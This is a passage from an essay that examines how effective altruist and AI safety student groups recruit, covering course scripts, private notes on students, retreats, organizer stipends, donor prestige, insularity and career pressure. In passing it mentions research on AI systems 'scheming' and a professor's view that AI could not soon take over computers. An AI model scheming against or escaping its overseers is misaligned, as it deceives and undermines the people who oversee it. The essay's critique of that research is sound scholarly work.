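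The use of scripts is the less serious of these complaints. Politicians read other people's words all the time. A script can also keep a beginner from getting things wrong, and some of the people running EA groups had known about EA for only a few months. A script becomes a problem when its writer chose the words because they win sign-ups and the listener takes them for ordinary conversation. An organizer could fix this by saying, "I'm going to read you our standard introduction."

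The hidden notes are harder to defend. Students who give their email addresses on a form to get emails don't expect an organizer to write down their doubts about medical school after a friendly lunch and use them to plan the next conversation. A group that needs such notes could tell people what it records and show them their own entries. Theo's rule of thumb was to avoid anything that many people would find creepy if they knew about it, and to ask a few friends outside EA before trying something new.

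James, who replied to Theo for the Global Challenges Project, supported asking outsiders. He had no immediate view on how groups should use contact software, though he disliked the business jargon. Nobody in that exchange really defended keeping the notes secret or said how many groups did it.

One organizer admitted to Theo that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, the organizer would "kind of want to" play them. That is only a wish, but a person who has it is no longer asking whether the student would be right to agree.

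### The skeptics who leave

Theo worried most about the people these methods drive away, and illustrated this with two invented students at the first session of an EA course. Alice has met plenty of people with strange ideas and expects such people to have arguments she can't answer on the spot. When she challenges some assumptions, the facilitators thank her but don't answer, and carry on as if the assumptions were settled. Bob has no idea what to do with his life and would like someone to tell him. He can't judge the arguments, but he wants them to be true because then he would have important work and a close group of friends. Alice comes away unimpressed, while Bob is thrilled. Theo suggested that an organizer who wants more committed members may prefer talking to Bob about becoming an organizer over talking to Alice about her objections.

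A friend of Theo's had an experience much like Alice's. Another friend liked the ideas but felt she couldn't half-join, so she didn't join at all, though she now has one of the careers that 80,000 Hours recommends. Theo also pointed to a survey of EA leaders in which the skills most in demand were government and policy expertise, management, setting priorities, founding organizations, and dealing with people, all of which ranked above technical knowledge of AI. Theo suspected that people with these skills take longer to win over, and that those who are good at setting priorities are especially likely to find flaws in what they hear.

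The filter would not have to be strong. Suppose 100 Alices and 100 Bobs come to a first meeting, and at each of three later stages 40% of the remaining Alices and 60% of the remaining Bobs continue. About six Alices and 22 Bobs are left, so the group is now more than three-quarters Bobs. The organizers would probably not notice, since people who leave rarely explain why.

Theo called the model speculative, and the evidence for it consists of Theo's own experience and that of a few friends. One reader fairly objected that it is just as easy to invent Cindy, an independent-minded skeptic who finds EA attractive, and Dennis, an aimless believer who signs up at some other table. Testing the model would not cost much. Theo suggested offering pizza to people who had dropped out of the course, including those who had never seemed promising, in exchange for their honest opinions.

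James agreed with all of Theo's specific advice but disagreed about the cause. Theo blamed organizers for targeting the number of "highly engaged EAs". In James's experience, most groups were too small and chaotic to pursue any target well. Their leaders had a few hours a week between classes, and it was easier to spend them on people who already agreed. James's view implies that groups need more resources, so that organizers have time for people like Alice. He may be right about the cause, but organizers with more time could also use it to find more people like Bob.

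James remembered that when he first discovered EA, its conclusions seemed so obvious that he couldn't understand why others didn't accept them, and he argued with them to little effect. He now tells organizers that it is "not your job to make someone an EA". They should make sure people have a chance to hear the ideas, and be at peace with some disagreeing. He thinks organizers who are in a hurry try to persuade people instead of patiently explaining the ideas.

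### A course that ends with AI

Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* appeared a year later, just after he resigned as president of Columbia's EA club. In it he made fun of the club's eight-week course. In his version, the course starts with the chance to do enormous good, then covers the difference between good and bad charities, and then asks students to empathize with animals. The fourth week is about how the world might end, the fifth is about people who don't exist yet, and the sixth is about how AI is going to kill everyone. In the seventh week students say what they think, and the facilitator briefly lectures any who criticize EA, and in the eighth it is time to fly to California.

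He admitted that he was exaggerating and had written more aggressively than he meant to. Still, he argued that students who liked the early weeks but doubted the later ones may decide that EA has no place for them. Those who stay are the ones persuaded by the later weeks, and some of them will teach the next course. Nearly every deeply involved EA he knew had settled on AI safety as the most pressing problem. The exceptions had come to EA already committed to animal welfare or with a strong background in biology.

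Every course has to end somewhere, but the need for some order doesn't justify an order that organizers chose because it gets students to agree. Organizers could be defended the way some people defend "nudges", by arguing that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be the salad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out the door to make him late for a job interview.

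Still, the course is much less worrying than the other practices in the table. Students have a week between meetings to look things up, and anyone can publish a syllabus. A course that pairs the readings on AI with the best objections would also be less persuasive if the readings' claims were false. Most of the risk comes from how a facilitator responds when a student disagrees.

Banerjee's chief evidence was that the two participants in his own discussion group who chose AI safety had no background in AI. He thought something had probably gone wrong if such people were convinced within a few weeks. Several readers replied that people without a degree in climate science may reasonably think climate change is the biggest problem, and that the introductory AI readings don't require much technical knowledge. Two people out of five is also weak evidence of groupthink. One reader suggested asking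 whether students could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard. This is a better test than Banerjee's, partly because it applies equally to the two students who chose global health.

He also suspected, in a caveat, that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence students. He thought that most of the people who become deeply involved already had a worldview close to EA's when they arrived. This considerably weakens the charge of conversion, since people who already half-agree need little converting. But his complaint about uniformity still stands, because a club that keeps only the people who already agreed will end up with one opinion even if nobody changes their mind.

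Jessica, who led CEA's university groups team, replied in a personal capacity. She shared the concern about how students reason, and described how her team interviewed organizers who wanted CEA's support. Interviewers raised several counterarguments to see how the applicant would handle them. One of the most common reasons for rejecting a group was that its organizers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them. She conceded that her team had missed some of these cases, and that CEA sometimes accepted organizers who were still learning. The interviews are a sensible filter, but they test what organizers know and can't show how they will treat a student who objects.

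Experiences evidently differed a lot. Jessica remembered her EA group as more skeptical and open than the rest of her campus. Another former organizer told a story "almost identical" to Banerjee's, of other members being unwilling to discuss criticisms of AI safety. MacAskill wrote that he too had felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He worried that his views would be very different if he had been among different people.

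### Five days away

Banerjee thought retreats were worse than the course because they disable a person's "epistemic immune system", his term for the ordinary habit of doubting what one hears. At the retreat he attended as a first-year student, he knew too little to reply to most of what people told him, so he nodded and said that it made sense. After each conversation he reminded himself not to change his mind too much, but he changed it anyway.

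He offered several reasons. A newcomer among strangers doesn't want to stand out by arguing with the hosts. People come to talk to each other, so nobody spends the evening considering counterarguments alone. Those who look into them at home already hold a much stronger belief than they did before. People at EA events also rewarded him socially for saying he cared about AI safety, but expected him to explain himself once he had stopped prioritizing it.

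A few conversations can mislead a student who weighs each one sensibly. Suppose the student thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, then meets five people who believe it. If each made up their mind independently, and people like them are twice as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false, the student should now think it about 78% likely. If all five got the idea from the same book, they count as one opinion, and the student should think it about 18% likely. If the organizers invited only believers, the student would have met five of them whether the claim was true or not, and should stay at 10%. Guests at a retreat have often read the same books, and the organizers chose them partly for their interest in the subject, so the number who agree is very weak evidence, though their arguments may be excellent.

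Those who value retreats acknowledge that they are intense. Jessica called them "high-variance" and apologized to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's events. But she rejected his account of how they work. In her view, most people never get a few days to think about large questions and whether to act on the answers, and at a retreat they can meet someone who has done so. She had often felt out of place at the first few she attended but was glad she had gone. She also thought it important that people have other friends to go back to who will challenge what they have heard.

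Someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, said its workshops deliberately used the same kind of intensity because it makes people receptive to new ways of thinking. The commenter had always considered this risky but was reassured because the staff taught only methods of reasoning. Many of the staff were convinced that AI might destroy humanity, but the commenter never heard them apply the techniques to AI safety. The commenter became much less enthusiastic about university recruitment after learning that student retreats used a similar atmosphere to promote a particular cause.

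That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, though a retreat about AI safety has to discuss AI. Organizers can still avoid asking students to make decisions there. A student who hears a strong case on Saturday and has to apply for something on Sunday has no chance to check it. If organizers sent the applications two weeks later, along with the best criticism they could find, they would lose some applicants, mostly people whose enthusiasm had faded soon after the retreat.

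### The comparison with religion

People often compare this kind of recruitment to religion, usually as a criticism. When Theo arrived at university, the EA group was offering newcomers a walk with a committee member who would talk about EA and give career advice. This felt to Theo like something a student religious group would do. Some people told Theo that EA wanted to trick students into signing away their future income, which may be a garbled version of the pledge many EAs make to give 10% to charity. Theo imagined that the pledge would make Alice think of a church tithe.

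Free books come up repeatedly in these discussions. A person who worked for EA London in 2018 recalled being told that they looked like free Bibles. An organizer in Cambridge had heard that they feel like doctrine because longtime members of the movement wrote them. A Boston group lends books instead, which is cheaper and suggests that readers might eventually be done with them. But another commenter, who had collected more than 50 free books at events, mostly in college, including the complete works of Adam Smith, didn't think EA was unusual in giving them away.

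The Cambridge organizer also reported that, at a fair for new students, people at a related group's table just past the EA table overheard about ten groups of three saying that EA was a cult. That is about 30 people, or 1% to 1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 students who came through. The true share who thought so must have been higher, since most people don't announce their opinions within earshot of the next table. It is unclear how much weight to give a remark made after a minute at a fair. One of Theo's friends freely called EA a cult but, as far as Theo knew, had never been to an EA event.

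Sports clubs and investment banks also court new students, so walks, free books and weekends away don't show that a group is manipulative. What happens to people who stop believing is better evidence. After resigning, Banerjee planned to keep spending time with the other Columbia organizers. The former organizer with the similar story had liked everyone in the club and was now estranged from nearly all of them. Neither described anyone trying to stop them from leaving. EA clubs may be less open than religious groups about what they believe. A student who accepts an invitation from a Bible study group knows what the hosts believe, but one who signs up to learn about doing good may not know that the organizers hope to interest them in AI.

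### What carries over to AI safety groups

A dedicated AI safety group avoids much of this last problem because its name tells students what the course is about before they join. *AI safety university groups*, an early post in favor of starting them, openly listed as an advantage that a reading group can make participants more likely to work in the field. It also noted that such groups attract many students whom general EA outreach would not have reached. But organizers can be open about the subject and still present only one side of it, for instance by leaving out arguments that a catastrophe is unlikely.

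Doubters may also be more isolated in an AI safety club. An EA club usually has a few members who care more about malaria or factory farming, and their presence can make it easier for others to question the focus on AI. When MacAskill proposed a separate AI safety movement, one reader worried that a split would leave both sides less intellectually diverse. Most people who work on global health don't belong to a movement, and another reader thought AI safety might be better off without one.

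Theo's argument about skeptics applies only partly to AI safety. Theo conceded that it makes sense to look for committed people there, since one person who works on the problem is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who merely think it sounds important. But Theo also believed that the best AI safety researchers reason unusually well. If so, a course that drives off people like Alice may deprive the field of its most valuable recruits.

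*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023) applies the criticism to such groups. Many organizers are not experts in AI, and they may tell students that a certain share of researchers fear a catastrophe without adding that expert opinion varies widely. Students may skim the readings, feel confused, and still accept the conclusion. The post recommends reading during the meeting, asking someone to summarize the argument, and checking whether participants can argue both for and against it. It also advises organizers to invite disagreement without letting weak objections pass out of politeness, and to avoid conversations whose goal is to persuade.

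The post includes the counterargument that people may do useful work without knowing exactly why it matters. This is probably true of an engineer who joins an existing project, but it is less plausible for a researcher who has to decide which problem to work on.

Several groups now read during meetings, though often for practical reasons. Lucy and Josh's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes sessions at the University of British Columbia (UBC) with about an hour of silent reading, an hour of discussion, and dinner. This format ensures that everyone has seen the argument before discussing it, but it doesn't give them time to look for opposing arguments. At the group's launch event, the organizers read out statements about AI and asked people to stand along a line from "agree" to "disagree". This exercise at least lets doubters see who else shares their doubts.

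The UBC organizers also collected some of the only published figures on whether such a course changes people's intentions. In the first and last sessions of their fall 2024 technical course, participants anonymously rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, and the median was 3.5 both times.

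Even that small rise may not be real, because six fewer people answered in the last session. If the 16 who answered then had all answered the first time too, and the missing six had averaged about 2.7, then the average among those who stayed was 3.69 from the start and the course didn't raise it. The sample is tiny, and students may need years to act on an argument, so the figures can't rule out a later effect. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a seven-week course turns undecided students into believers. Josh had hoped that strong arguments alone would lead many students to change their plans, but he and Lucy concluded that organizing a group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans".

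They had trouble winning over even their own members. They had advertised a broad idea of AI safety that included bias and deepfakes, so most people who joined wanted to talk about present-day harms, and they consistently outnumbered those worried about extinction. They suggest that organizers who want to focus on catastrophes start small, make that focus part of the group's culture, and only then expand. This would make the group easier to run, but anyone who joined later with doubts would find that the other members had already made up their minds.

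Organizers elsewhere are putting more effort into persuasion. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative wants more of its outside speakers to explain why AI safety matters. It is adding a trip to a coffee shop between the second and third sessions of its course, and advises other groups to end every event by telling members what to do next. It reasons that people need frequent contact before they will consider changing careers. That may be true, but frequent contact would also help a group win people over if its claims were wrong. The organizers observed that almost everyone who continued in the field had shown an interest early. This suggests, as Banerjee's caveat did, that most of the people they recruit were already inclined to believe.

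Belief in short timelines adds to the pressure. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* describes field-building as "on a deadline", because AI systems may soon do the research that recruits would be training for. Someone who believes this will find it hard to be as patient as James recommends. However, the post advises groups to concentrate on professors and on graduate students with relevant skills. Both are much better able to argue back than a first-year undergraduate. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* suggests replacing some discussion with projects and practical skills, as organizers at the University of Southern California have tried with 30 students. Students who run experiments can test some claims for themselves, though not the claim that a future system will escape human control.

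Retreats have changed least. *Are we cooked?* (2026) contains notes by the Carnegie Mellon student edwardf8 on a three-day workshop that the MIT and Harvard AI safety groups held that March. On the flight there, the student wrote down, for later comparison, that the world would not end in five years, that AI companies deserved distrust, and that nobody should drop out of college over AI. By the first night, the student was beginning to see the case for working at a leading AI company. On the second day, the conversations and thinking lasted from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. Several speakers warned that AI might automate research within two or three years.

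Much of this resembles Banerjee's account, including what came afterwards. The student felt "alone" for a couple of days, and learned that other people who go to these workshops feel the same. But there was more open disagreement than Banerjee remembered. The student argued with other guests on the last day and again on the bus, and one speaker had asked audience members for their own estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. On the flight home, the student took the possibility of automated research more seriously than before but was still not convinced. The student also still thought that governments should regulate AI much more strictly, and still planned to go to graduate school.

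## Donor money, paid organizers and the outside critics

Donors have paid some of the students who run these courses and retreats. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that an undergraduate leader could receive up to $80,000 a year from Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship. The package also included $14,500 towards health insurance, and the leader's group could get a budget of up to $100,000.

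Open Philanthropy replied publicly that most organizers got much less than the $80,000. It prorated that amount, so only someone who organized full time, such as a student taking a gap year in an expensive city, could receive all of it. Nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000. Open Philanthropy gave one American group's costs as typical: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat, or $7,500 in all.

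The fellowship spent an average of about $17,000 per listed place per year on pay and expenses, less than a tenth of the maximum package, which supports this reply. But the rate of pay was high for a student job. A salary of $80,000 for 2,000 hours of work is $40 an hour, and at that rate a student who spent ten hours a week on a group for 30 weeks would have made $12,000.

The Post also wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI." Open Philanthropy agreed that it had spent that much on AI over eight years, if its grants for EA and existential risk are included. It said that less than 5% of the money, or under $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The Post did mention that the half billion also paid for think tanks, prizes and research, but a reader who had just read about "an army of elite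 college students" could easily have assumed that the whole sum went to campus recruitment.

### Whether to pay organizers

Running a group well takes many hours, and a student who has to earn money may not be able to work them unpaid. A group that relies on volunteers will therefore tend to have leaders who don't need a job. Paying organizers also lets a recent graduate run a group full time for a year before starting a career.

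Most of the published arguments against paying organizers come from EA clubs. Banerjee, the former president of Columbia's, thought it odd that he received "an outrageous amount of money" for work that students in other clubs do for nothing. He doubted that the money made organizers work much harder. Another former organizer, from a similar club, thought the money had benefited only the students who received it.

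The complaint that paying organizers is odd seems to me the weaker one. Universities pay students to tutor and to look after dormitories, and nobody finds that sinister, although those students don't work for an outside donor with a view to promote. The point about effort is more serious, but existing organizers are the wrong people to ask because they had time to organize. The strongest case for pay is that of students who never became organizers because they were working restaurant shifts.

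Paying organizers can also reward them for holding a particular belief. The organizer who had left the similar club was "quite certain" that CEA would have provided funding in return for falsely claiming to prioritize AI safety, which the organizer was unwilling to do. The organizer never applied on those terms, so this is a suspicion. Another reader of Banerjee's post described a slower process that doesn't require anyone to lie. Donors who pay organizers must think that money affects what students do, and it would be strange if it affected how many hours they work but never their opinions. An organizer who sees which cause attracts funding may start to favor it, partly to avoid the discomfort of promoting something they doubt. If many paid organizers later take full-time jobs in the movement, the bias adds up. The reader had no complete solution but thought funders should err on the side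 of paying too little.

Organizers at a dedicated AI safety group don't have to guess which cause the donor prefers, but they still lose money if they change their minds and resign. The amount depends on what else they could earn. A student who works 300 hours a year for a group at $40 an hour, and could earn $15 an hour at the campus library, would lose $7,500 a year by resigning. If the group also paid $15 an hour, the student would lose nothing by resigning, and students who needed the income could still afford to organize.

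Critics proposed lower pay, or pay only for students who need it. Need-based pay would save money and answer the argument about access. However, it would put the pressure to keep believing on the students who can least afford to lose a stipend. A funder could reduce that pressure by promising to pay through the end of the term even if the organizer resigns.

Funders have since moved towards paying fewer people. CEA made its stipends opt-in. Under Pathfinder, only selected graduate students can get a stipend. When Kairos announced the program's terms, it had not decided whether these students would be contractors or employees.

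An undergraduate who runs an AI safety group today can therefore get mentoring and money for pizza, but usually no wages. This removes most of the oddity of paying students to organize and most of their financial incentive to hold a particular belief. It also removes support for undergraduates who need to work, while graduate students, who often already have university stipends, remain eligible. The rule is the same at every university, but it probably excludes more potential organizers where more students have jobs.

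### Buying a university's name

Critics outside the movement have focused more on what donors get from universities than on stipends. The Post described colleges as "a pathway to prestige" as well as a place to recruit. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had written in 2016 that people had little status or money to gain by focusing on risks from AI. According to the Post, Open Philanthropy then set out to build a supply of young people who would join top companies and push for change from inside.

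Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group. The grants went to Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, who has spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change. The two had developed a freshman class on preventing human extinction.

Despite the money, Edwards was clearly skeptical that AI would end humanity. He told the Post that AI would not take over the computers it needed to do so, because there were too many humans in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years. He still considered climate change the bigger threat, though ChatGPT had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. Luby found the arguments about AI more persuasive and reordered his lessons to help students see the imminent risks.

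But a donor can gain prestige without changing any professor's mind. A conference with Stanford's name on it makes a subject look established to students, journalists and officials who will never ask what Edwards thinks. This objection depends on the university being elite, because the same $1.5 million would have paid for at least as much research at a little-known college but given the subject far less credibility.

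Open Philanthropy defends its funding by arguing that somebody had to go first. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that theoretical risks from AI had received too little attention, partly because people saw them as speculative, and compared them to pandemics before the coronavirus. In 2023, AI safety gained more from the support of two founders of modern AI than it could have from any campus initiative. That spring, Yoshua Bengio signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology.

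Student organizers were also careful about which academics they approached. In a plan for Stanford AI Alignment, Mukobi proposed to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect the group's reputation. It is hard to defend seeking a university's prestige while avoiding the professors most likely to object, even if the immediate motive was only to prevent embarrassment.

### Attention to present harms

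Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, told the Post that "the conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists argue that fear of a future catastrophe distracts from harm AI already does. Their examples include racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage, and companies that train models on artists' work without paying for it.

Levine agreed that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response. He argued that it and the larger risks both arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. In its public reply, Open Philanthropy also drew a comparison with climate change, arguing that worrying about a large rise in sea level doesn't distract anyone from this year's storms, and that some of the same safeguards help with both.

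This reply works for only one of Gebru's two examples. A bank may not want its mortgage model to discriminate, and better methods of controlling AI could help it prevent that. But when a company copies artists' work without permission, its system is doing what the company wants. Research on making AI follow its developers' intentions won't help the artists, who need a court, a law or a union. The same is true of much AI-powered surveillance.

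Attention is scarcer for students than for newspapers. A newspaper can cover both the control of future AI systems and discriminatory lending, but a student who makes a career of one usually won't work on the other. Edwards expected his Stanford students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some were more interested in AI destroying mankind. Neither he nor the Post shows that those students would otherwise have worked on the problems he had in mind, and some might have become ordinary software engineers.

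Gebru's objection applies at any university, but it has more force at elite ones if their graduates are more likely to write laws and run newspapers. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society made a similar complaint about Washington in an interview with Justin Hendrix for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). He said EA and longtermist nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much attention that was taking away from other concerns.

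Funding for other concerns has grown, however. In October 2025, ten foundations pledged to spend $500 million on AI and democracy, education, culture, work and security. Leclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, calls this about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety in a year. But the pledge covers five years, and $100 million a year is less than Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team alone gave away in 2025. The pledge suggests that AI safety funding hasn't prevented other donors from acting, though the imbalance Gebru complains of remains.

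*Big bang, low bar* (2023) defends attention to extinction by proposing a general rule that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence we should need before taking a risk seriously. This rule is sensible but limited. Taking a risk seriously could mean funding 50 researchers or 50,000, and the rule doesn't determine which of several serious problems a student should choose.

Part of the dispute is about the word "safety". One natural definition covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include Gebru's work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how researchers and organizations in the field talk. The University of British Columbia group ran into this conflict when its broad advertising attracted mostly students who cared about present harms. Campus groups can at least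 state in their advertising which harms their courses cover.

Gebru has also made a broader charge in a paper with Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety. The paper links the race to build AGI to a set of ideologies that includes EA and transhumanism, the hope of using technology to move beyond human biology. Torres told Hendrix that without these ideologies almost nobody would be talking about AGI. Even if that history is right, the risk could still be real. A student can think that the people who first worried about AGI also helped bring it about, and then conclude that more people should work on controlling it.

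### Forums in place of expert review

Edwards mainly criticized how the field checks its ideas. He noted that online forums work somewhat like peer review, since people revise their posts in response to comments, and he liked how readable the writing was. But experts outside the community never vet it, and he described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out."

This matters on campus because a first-year student can't check most of the readings and has to trust that someone competent did. The objection would be at least as strong at a community college as at Stanford, because a doubtful Stanford student can ask someone in the computer science department.

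Peer reviewers can tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but they have no special way to check a forecast about machines that don't exist yet. Edwards's own forecast of 20 or 30 years with humans in the loop was a remark to a reporter, and no journal had reviewed it either.

The most detailed academic study of the AI safety community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. It examines how people in the field build and maintain a community through social, intellectual and organizational habits in four areas: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes the study's method as ethnography, the close observation of a group's practices.

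Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Forums and career advisers bring in people who produce forecasts and papers, which give the next recruits a reason to join. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organizations, which keeps the community's ideas in public debate. They also describe close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group's large influence on policy.

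Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a technology company. They say this approximates a very real path. But campus clubs are not one of the four places they examine, so the study is more informative about the community that recruits enter than about how clubs recruit them. They also chose not to study other communities, including AI ethics, in depth, so they can show that AI safety researchers are close-knit but not that they are more close-knit than other academics. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers did find that safety and ethics researchers mostly stay within their own groups, with fragile links between the two.

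Ahmed told Hendrix that she started the project in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to strengthen a community she had noticed as a graduate student at Berkeley. His foundation sometimes paid for computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. According to Ahmed, some of them saw this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the donor's ideology. She also kept meeting people in EA merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Ahmed's examples are anecdotes, but they are close to what Banerjee worried about at Columbia.

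The study appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue that Metcalf edited with Jenna Burrell. Burrell told Hendrix that they had looked for papers on power that were struggling to get published, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had often objected to papers that criticized the computing community. That may well be true, and a sympathetic review can still be rigorous. But people in AI safety give much the same reasons for using their own forums, and Edwards's objection ought to apply to both groups.

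### Insularity in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 talk hosted by the Science & Justice Research Center at the University of California, Santa Cruz, Ahmed used the phrase "epistemic monoculture" and presented early findings from interviews with people who work on alignment. Some people in the field already held a similar view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that being too insular was among the field's mistakes that interviewees named most often in 2023 and early 2024.

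In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in Transformer in late 2025, Celia Ford argues that the field is so close-knit that groupthink can pass for truth. A few donors with ties to EA pay for much of its training and research. Funders and researchers, many of them in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, also live together, date one another and share offices. Ford disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which makes her criticism more credible, since the article describes Coefficient Giving as part of the problem.

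She gives some examples of how this affects research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, rediscover existing methods because they ignore the usual academic venues. Another group of researchers compared work on "scheming" by AI systems to ape-language studies from 50 years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into their results. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the scheming papers. These problems don't prove that the findings are wrong, but outside reviewers might catch them.

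Ford gives a fair account of why people avoid journals. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which feels very long to someone who expects superintelligence within a decade, and some reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, heard weaker reasons when he asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

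Several readers told Transformer that the criticism was out of date. One wrote that programs had recruited mainly among EAs and rationalists before ChatGPT because most interested people were in those groups, but that they now recruit more widely, for example by advertising on LinkedIn. Another said that most MATS participants publish at a major conference, and that the British government's AI Security Institute had worked hard to involve traditional academics. The first reader also doubted that academia would look any less insular in a fair comparison, though nobody in the exchange offered one.

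Other readers agreed with Ford. One who runs an AI safety program said the field hurries and doesn't check its assumptions enough. Another, a lawyer, pointed out that researchers learn to describe their work in terms a particular funder likes, such as the number of people who will "convert" to full-time AI safety work.

Recruiting at a few universities is only one possible cause of insularity. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for his team, told Ford that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a "random person from the internet." Students whose groups send them to retreats in Berkeley get to know people like Altair, so a field that recruits at a handful of campuses will keep hiring from a small circle. But groups at a hundred ordinary universities could produce an equally insular field if they all taught one curriculum and sent their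 best members to the same retreats.

The argument has since widened from research to politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a technical community that raised the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. On the research side, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers document their methods, publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems. Outsiders could then check the field's claims, even if people in the field still lived together and read the same forums. Student groups could adopt these practices for their own projects now, since doing so doesn't require a famous university or a large grant.

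## Pressure on students to change their plans

A student who tries an introductory course in AI safety risks wasting a few evenings. Some students go on to change their major, turn down a job offer, take a leave of absence or drop out. If an organizer's advice is wrong, a student may be set back a few courses by changing majors or end up without a degree after dropping out.

Organizers give a student advice when they describe the options, including ones they would not choose themselves. They give encouragement when they add that the student is good enough to apply. Encouragement becomes pressure when the student would lose something by saying no, such as friends or the feeling of being a decent person. An organizer who calls AI an emergency may be giving sincere advice, but a student who believes it and still chooses to become an architect has to accept having refused to help in an emergency.

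One reader of Asya Bergal's 2026 essay on recruitment had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills, experience or interests. The reader asked why somebody who had spent a decade feeding the homeless should switch. Another reader answered that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. This reader wrote that "we're in an emergency" and that a lot of people, though not everyone, should drop what they are doing.

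That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether they are one of those people. The doctors also brought a profession they could presumably return to, whereas a second-year student who leaves has much less to bring and no profession yet.

80,000 Hours concedes in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that recruiters can steer people into work where they do less good than they otherwise would have, but it thinks this is much rarer than success. In its view, recruiters are mostly getting people to think harder about their careers, "not forcing them down a particular path", and people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. The last claim is more plausible for a 35-year-old engineer than for a 19-year-old who has never had a full-time job and got most of the relevant facts from the person giving the advice.

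### The case for switching now

The argument that a student should switch immediately usually depends on four premises: very powerful AI will arrive soon, so later work may come too late; the student can do something useful before then; somebody has a place for the student; and the student can return to the old plan if things go badly.

A student can accept some of these claims and reject others. A student who is sure of being able to return can risk being wrong about the other claims, while one who can't return needs them to be nearly certain.

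### How much time is left

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required the AI to outperform even very good professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

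Other forecasters look at how quickly AI systems are improving. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published that April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, AI would go from completing 16-hour tasks to completing tasks of about 2,000 hours, a full working year, in roughly two and a half years. The trend may not last, and a system that can finish one long task can't necessarily replace an employee.

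One reader of Bergal's essay, who wanted recruiters to spend less on beginners, expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028. A student who is 20 now would be 22 by then, but 44 by the date the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave. Both forecasts deserve consideration, and the Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. An organizer who gives students only one of these dates is hiding the most important uncertainty in their decision.

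### How soon a student can be useful

The reader who expected such systems in 2028 also guessed that half of newcomers would never catch up with AI at research. The reader argued that people without enough background might end up managing a team of AI agents until another agent could manage it instead. They would also get fewer chances to advance, because mentors would gain nothing by working with them. The reader accepted that this applied much less to policy and communications.

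The funder's side pointed to students who had become useful within a year, and thought the worry applied mainly to high school students. Someone else added that newcomers can use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge. Nobody in the exchange offered data, and the students who became useful within a year may be a few exceptional cases.

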